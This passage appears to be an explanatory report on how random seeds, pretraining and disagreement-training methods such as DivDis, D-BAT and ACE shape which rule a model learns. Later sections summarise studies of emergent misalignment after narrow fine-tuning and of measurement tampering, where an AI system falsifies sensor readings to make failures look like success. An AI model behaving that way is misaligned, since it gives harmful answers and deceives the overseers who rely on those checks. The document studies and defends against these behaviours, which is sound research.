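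The runs began with similar predictions because each gave every word about the same probability. They became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. After about step 2,000, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

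Runs converged on similar predictions for common words and for function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were less alike than before training. An average over ordinary text can therefore miss differences in unusual cases, which are often where candidate rules disagree.

Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases when models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It isn't clear whether this continues in much larger models, since their largest model is tiny by current standards. If it does, repeated runs would become more predictable but not necessarily more correct, because they could all converge on the same shortcut.

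### How pretraining favours some rules over others

Pretraining can shape a model's later behaviour more than the fine-tuning data do. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data, with three seeds per combination of model and dataset.

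The resulting models were more similar to others with the same pretraining than to others with the same fine-tuning data. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. The effect is clear, but the groups overlap a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the pretraining text may not be the only cause. Some individual biases were nearly zero with one seed and much higher with another.

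Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive to pretrain the same model on different texts. Sellam and colleagues did this on a smaller scale by continuing to train each of their 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation with employment statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26. This took 50,000 steps, about 2.5% of the two million used in the original pretraining. A designer could therefore make the stereotype less useful to the model and shift the whole range of outcomes without a new pretraining run.

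Pretraining from scratch on the altered text lowered the average further, to 0.19, but the additional improvement was not statistically significant. In this case, continuing to train existing models gave most of the benefit with much less compute.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave harmfully". A developer who wants only the narrow behaviour might hope that some seeds produce it.

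In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They compared each fine-tuned model with a version trained on secure code, using completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither.

The three mixed cases don't necessarily show that one seed produced the narrow rule and the other the broad one. Llama-3.1-70B was more misaligned than its secure-code version with both seeds, by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one and 2.06 with the other, but only the larger difference was statistically significant. The run with the smaller difference may have learned a weaker form of the same behaviour.

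Two seeds are also too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. Even for a model that became misaligned with both seeds, up to 78% of runs could learn the narrow rule. The same seed gave the larger effect in all five affected models, perhaps because it gave them all the same order of examples. If so, the five results are not fully independent.

When to stop training seemed to matter more than the choice of seed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the coding task without significant misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40. In the other two misaligned runs, the last safe version had learned 75% and 87%. To find these versions, a developer still needs questions that reveal the broad misalignment.

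In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead varied the training schedule while fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which might have moved training into a different valley of the loss landscape. No run gave clearly safer answers than another while fitting the training data at least as well, and apparent advantages shrank as the researchers tested the models on more questions. The result covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the narrow rule can be hard to reach even when a developer varies more than the seed.

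Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's internal signals before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get harmful answers afterwards. In models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets, these signals accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores across questions. Some of the outcome therefore seems to depend on the starting model, which stays the same when only the fine-tuning seed changes.

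## Combining independent runs and training runs to disagree

If a new seed changes little, a designer can still combine repeated runs or train them to differ. A plain ensemble combines the predictions of several models trained separately in the same way with different seeds. It can use every feature its members have learned, so its accuracy helps show whether they learned different features. When one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, the members mostly learn the same features. Disagreement training, in which several models fit the same labels but give different answers on unlabelled inputs, can then find the intended rule with as few as two models, provided suitable unlabelled inputs are available.

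### When averaging runs helps

Shah and colleagues trained ensembles on data with one linear feature that was 75% accurate and many 7-slab features that were always accurate. Every network used only the linear feature. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all scored 75%, because their members made the same mistakes, which averaging couldn't correct.

On the data with only 5-slab features, separate networks had learned different features. Combining five networks raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and combining ten raised it by about 20. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple but unreliable features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape.

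Networks can also contain different features even when their answers are the same. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, joined the internal signals of networks trained with different seeds and used them for new tasks. The joined signals worked better than those of a single network of the same total size, but added little on the original task. This is good evidence that seeds affect which features a network learns. However, those features affect answers only after someone trains a new classifier on the joined signals, with labels from the new task.

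In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) measured how the benefit of averaging depends on the shortcut. Hidayat placed black digits on photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of photographs, so a network could get every label right by memorising the backgrounds. More backgrounds per digit made this harder. Hidayat then shuffled the backgrounds between digits and compared single networks with ensembles of eight.

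With eight backgrounds per digit, the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With four, it raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, single networks already scored above 91%. Averaging therefore helped most when single networks sometimes followed the shortcut.

The benefit also depended on the test backgrounds. With four backgrounds per digit, the ensemble raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6% on new backgrounds, a much larger gain than on shuffled ones. This is probably because a shuffled background leads all the networks to the same wrong digit, while a new one leads them to different mistakes.

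These networks used squared error as their loss. With cross-entropy, the more common choice for classification, and eight backgrounds per digit, accuracy on shuffled backgrounds was about 38% for one network and 37% for eight networks. Averaging reinforces whichever answer is already more common. If nine networks vote between the digit and the background, and each independently chooses the digit 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If that chance is only 40%, the majority is right about 27% of the time. If only one run in a hundred learns the intended rule, the other runs in an ensemble will almost always outvote it.

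An ensemble also uses computing power that could have gone into a larger model. In one comparison, Hidayat found that a single larger network scored 25 percentage points higher than an ensemble of two smaller ones with nearly the same total number of weights.

### Penalising models that respond to the same features

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many models together and penalised them for responding to the same features. The method compares their input gradients, which measure how much a model's top score changes when each input value changes slightly. The total loss is

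Σ L(gᵢ) + λ Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

L(gᵢ) is the ordinary classification loss of model i. The second sum covers every pair of models and every training example h, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product is large when two models respond strongly to the same input values.

For example, suppose an input has one number for colour and one for shape. A model whose score is twice the colour value has the gradient (2, 0), and the gradients of two such models have a dot product of 4. If one model's score is instead twice the shape value, its gradient is (0, 2) and the dot product is zero. Both models can still fit the training labels, but their answers diverge on inputs unlike the training data.

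The researchers tested this on four-part pictures like those described earlier. Each picture contained a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle, and each part predicted the label in training. They first trained five sets of 32 ordinary networks with different seeds. All 160 networks used only the handwritten digit, which puts the upper limit on the hit rate for the other three parts at about 2%.

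The table shows the best model's accuracy, averaged over five repeats, when only one of the four pictures predicts the label. Guessing would score 50%. The last row gives the accuracy of networks trained on data where only that picture predicted the label.

| Models | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
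| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained on that picture alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Eight models trained to differ found features that 160 ordinary runs had missed. This is strong evidence that the training method can matter much more than the number of seeds. But the researchers used the test labels to pick the best model for each column, so the results show what the set contained, not how easily a designer could have found the best model in it.

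The gains on more natural data were much smaller. One task was to recognise activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on images of climbing on rock. The best of 64 ordinary models scored 64.9%, and the best of 64 trained with the penalty scored 67.1%. Two other penalties, which applied to each model separately and didn't encourage variety, reached 67.0%. On a set of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, the penalty raised the best score among 64 models from 82.9% to 84.2%. In both tasks, the researchers again used the test labels to choose the best model.

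Another approach removes the features that an earlier model used. Morwani and colleagues did this with a method called OrthoP. They trained a network, identified the few directions in its input that largely determined its answers, deleted those directions from the data, and trained a second network on what remained. Both were small networks trained on the internal activations of the same fixed, pretrained image network.

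On pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, the second network was almost as accurate as the first (89.9% compared with 90.3%), so the deleted directions were not the only useful ones. The less accurate network in the OrthoP pair avoided 14.5% of the other's mistakes, compared with 2.9% for two independently trained networks. The OrthoP networks were therefore more varied, but they still shared most of their mistakes. Morwani and colleagues tested the robustness of OrthoP ensembles only against random noise added to the inputs, so their results don't show that OrthoP finds the intended rule.

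### Using unlabelled inputs

Neither of these methods requires information about what new inputs look like. Three others use unlabelled inputs from the conditions where the model will be used, and train the models to disagree on them. These three differ mainly in how much disagreement they require.

DivDis, the method Lee and colleagues used for their disagreeing bird classifiers, trains several classifiers on top of one shared network. It asks for their answers on the unlabelled inputs to be statistically independent, meaning that one classifier's answer tells you nothing about the other's. It penalises their mutual information,

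I(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs to which classifier 1 gives answer a and classifier 2 gives answer b. The sum covers all pairs of answers, and it is zero if the answers are independent. The full loss adds this penalty to the ordinary losses on the labelled data. An optional extra term keeps each classifier's overall proportion of answers near an expected value, so that it can't become independent by giving every unlabelled input the same label.

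Lee and colleagues rewarded independent answers rather than different ones because two classifiers can always disagree while using the same feature. If one always gives the opposite answer to the other, its answers are perfectly predictable from the other's, so the mutual information penalty is as high as for two identical classifiers.

D-BAT, introduced by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, asks for as much disagreement as possible. It trains the first model in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on every unlabelled input. With two classes, the penalty for each unlabelled input is

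A = −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that model 1 gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models choose different classes, if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The second model minimises its ordinary loss plus α times the average of A. Pagliardini and colleagues trained the models one after the other because training them together was unstable.

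They argue that a second model disagreeing as much as possible with the first estimates how wrong the first could be, even without labels. If the intended rule fits the training data, it is one of the rules the second model could have learned, so the first model can't differ more from it than from the most different rule that fits. Unlike Teney and colleagues, they trained each model as a separate network, because a shared network may already have discarded the feature the second model needs.

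ACE asks for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled inputs. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, start from the small differences that two classifiers already have. They find the k inputs on which classifier 1 is most likely to answer 0 while classifier 2 answers 1, and train both to give those answers more confidently. They do the same for the k inputs on which the classifiers are most likely to give the reverse answers. The loss on the unlabelled inputs is

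(1/k) Σ [−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ [−log p₁(1) − log p₂(0)],

where the first sum covers the first k inputs and the second sum covers the others. ACE leaves the remaining unlabelled inputs alone, so the classifiers can still agree on them.

### Two models and four images

Suppose the training set contains only red circles, labelled 0, and blue squares, labelled 1. The four unlabelled images are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The colour rule labels them 0, 0, 1, 1, and the shape rule labels them 0, 1, 0, 1. The rules disagree only on the red square and the blue circle.

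The table gives the penalty on the unlabelled images for three pairs of models, assuming every model gives 99% probability to its chosen label and ACE uses k = 1. It leaves out DivDis's optional term. A lower penalty is better.

| Pair of models | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow colour | 0.60 | 3.92 | 9.23 |
| Colour and shape | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| Colour and reversed colour | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

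All three methods penalise a pair of colour models more than a pair with one colour model and one shape model. DivDis also penalises a pair in which the second model reverses the colour rule. The other two methods have to rely on the training labels to exclude that pair. A model that labels red circles as 1 has a training loss of 4.61 per example, compared with 0.01 for a model that follows shape.

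D-BAT has a further problem here, because it also trains the models to disagree about red circles. If α is 1, a shape model can lower its total loss by reducing its confidence on red circles and blue squares from 99% to about 67%. If α is 0.1, its confidence would only fall to about 96%. D-BAT can still find the shape rule in this example if α is small, but too large a value makes the model less confident in labels it has already seen.

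### How much better than separate seeds

On the bird pictures where the background always predicted the label, choosing between two DivDis classifiers gave 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination, far higher than choosing between two independently trained networks. By default, DivDis makes this choice using labels for the 16 images on which the classifiers disagree most. Teney and colleagues' method scored 33.4% when Lee and colleagues tried it with two models. Two may be too few for that method, since it did better with dozens of models in the four-picture task.

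They also used the images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. When the digit predicted every training label, ordinary training did no better than guessing on new combinations. DivDis scored over 75%, and a single label was enough to choose the better classifier.

DivDis also worked in a case where nobody had built a shortcut into the data. The task was to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, using about 456,000 labelled images from other hospitals and 600,000 unlabelled ones from the new hospital. DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used the unlabelled images. This comparison doesn't include independently trained networks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from disagreement.

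Results were worse on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the shortcut was gender. On the standard version of this dataset, which contains some exceptions to the shortcut, DivDis scored 55.0% on the hardest group. A method that gives extra weight to training examples that an earlier model got wrong scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, and 40.6% when they tuned it without them. If the training data contain exceptions and the designer can identify them, using those exceptions may work better than training models to disagree.

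These methods use far less compute than hundreds of separate runs. A DivDis training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one, mainly because it processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one.

### The mix rate

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the candidate rules disagree, which is 50% in the four-image example. Daniels and colleagues checked whether the correct pair of rules gets the lowest possible loss under each method, and showed that each method works properly only at certain mix rates.

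For DivDis, the mix rate has to equal the rate at which independent answers would differ:

r = p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0),

where p₁(0) is now the share of all the unlabelled inputs that rule 1 puts in class 0. If both rules put half the inputs in each class, r is 50%. Suppose instead that colour and shape disagree on only 10 of 100 unlabelled images. The correct pair then has a mutual information of 0.37, not zero. The classifiers can lower the penalty by disagreeing on about 40 more images, even though colour and shape agree on all of them.

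D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the correct pair only if the mix rate is 100%, as it would be if the unlabelled images were all red squares and blue circles. DivDis would do badly on those images, because the colour and shape rules always give opposite answers there, and DivDis treats constant disagreement as a sign that the two classifiers use the same feature.

ACE only needs a lower limit on the mix rate. If the designer sets the limit at 10% and the true rate is 30%, the correct pair can still reach the lowest loss. If the designer sets it at 50% and the true rate is 10%, ACE has to find 50 disagreements in 100 images when only 10 exist. A limit that is much too low is safer, but ACE then learns from only a few of the useful images.

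Daniels and colleagues tested these predictions on six image, text and artificial datasets, with mix rates from 10% to 100% and three seeds per setting. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse further from those rates. Of all the methods, ACE with a 10% limit did best at a rate of 10%, and ACE with a 50% limit did best at 50% and above but poorly at lower rates.

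These results fit the mathematics well, but ACE's developers ran the comparison and have a commercial interest in the method. A patent on ACE is pending, and the company Aligned AI, where two of the researchers work, partly funded the project. The researchers also used test labels to decide which classifier to score on which rule, so the results measure whether the method found both rules, not whether a designer could tell them apart.

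D-BAT also did badly on some datasets because it relies on the first model, trained in the ordinary way, to learn one clear rule. If two features are about equally easy to learn, the first model may use a mixture of both, which leaves the second with no clear rule to disagree with. In a version of the bird task with some exceptions to the shortcut, D-BAT averaged 60.2% accuracy at recognising birds. When the researchers trained the first model on labels for the background instead, the second model's accuracy rose to 89.6%. This suggests that D-BAT is best suited to data with one dominant shortcut, where plain ensembles are least useful.

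The same experiment gives a rough comparison of the methods on more realistic data. The table shows accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% (10.2) |
| D-BAT | 33.1% (23.4) |
| ACE, limit of 10% | 53.9% (12.8) |
| DivDis | 67.7% (8.1) |
| ACE, limit of 50% | 70.9% (2.3) |

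The difference between ACE and DivDis is small compared with the variation in DivDis's results. The choice of limit made a much larger difference.

A designer usually doesn't know the mix rate, because measuring it directly would require knowing both rules. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of limits and choosing the highest one that doesn't make the loss on held-out data much worse. This gave a very clear signal on artificial data and a moderately clear one on photographs. However, they used the true mix rates and test results to decide how much worse was acceptable, so the procedure still needs testing on new datasets. It also takes many runs, so it saves less computation over repeated training.

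### Agents and tampered measurements

Two applications are closer to problems in AI alignment. The first is CoinRun, the game where ordinary agents run past the coin after it is moved. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2023 that an ACE agent solved this problem without any reward information from the new levels. This is encouraging because no one had to tell the agent that the coin was still the goal. But the designers knew the two candidate goals in advance, and the result comes from ACE's own developers.

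The other application is measurement tampering, where an AI system makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the measurements that people use to check the outcome. For example, someone might steal a diamond from a vault and tamper with the sensors so that they show it is still there. Daniels and colleagues trained models on trusted cases, in which the measurements were always accurate, and on unlabelled cases, about 10% of which were fake successes. A model could fit the trusted cases by predicting either whether the diamond is safe or whether the sensors show that it is safe.

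In these datasets, the designer can tell the two classifiers apart without new labels. Tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so when the classifiers disagree, the intended one should be the one that answers "not safe". ACE can build this into its loss by rewarding disagreement in only that direction. The designer then doesn't have to recognise a successful run afterwards, but only because they already know how the two rules differ.

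The researchers tested language models with 350 million and one billion weights on two datasets, with eight seeds each. They scored each method by how well it ranked real successes above fake ones. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, but a method that trains a model to detect evidence of tampering did best on both. ACE was within one percentage point of that method on the diamond task. ACE didn't use the separate measurements in the untrusted cases, so it might still be useful if an AI system never left traces of a failed attempt to tamper.

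### When disagreement finds the wrong rule

The three methods that use unlabelled inputs need some of those inputs to be disambiguating. If every unlabelled image is a red circle or a blue square, the colour rule and the shape rule give the same answer on all of them. Training models to disagree on these images therefore doesn't push them to learn one rule each, and any disagreement they learn must come from something else.

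Even complete disagreement between two models can leave many possible rules. For the original coloured shapes, 729 labellings fit the training pictures. Suppose the first model follows colour and the second disagrees with it on all six unfamiliar combinations. That leaves the second model two possible labels for each combination, so 2⁶ = 64 labellings remain, only one of which is the shape rule. The method relies on simplicity bias to make the shape rule more likely than the other 63.

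Daniels and colleagues warn that models that fit the labelled data may still disagree because of unrelated features. For instance, if the unlabelled photographs are slightly darker than the training photographs, a model could learn to classify bright photographs by colour and reverse its answers for dark ones. This model would be useless, even though it would fit every training label and disagree with the colour model on every unlabelled photograph.

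The result also depends on the number of models. When colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label, networks favoured colour first and scale second. Two models trained to disagree would probably learn colour and scale, so a designer who wanted shape would need at least three models. Teney and colleagues warn that too few models can leave the intended feature mixed with a shortcut, while too many can split the intended rule into parts that no single model combines. They do not guarantee that any number of models will include one that learned the intended rule.
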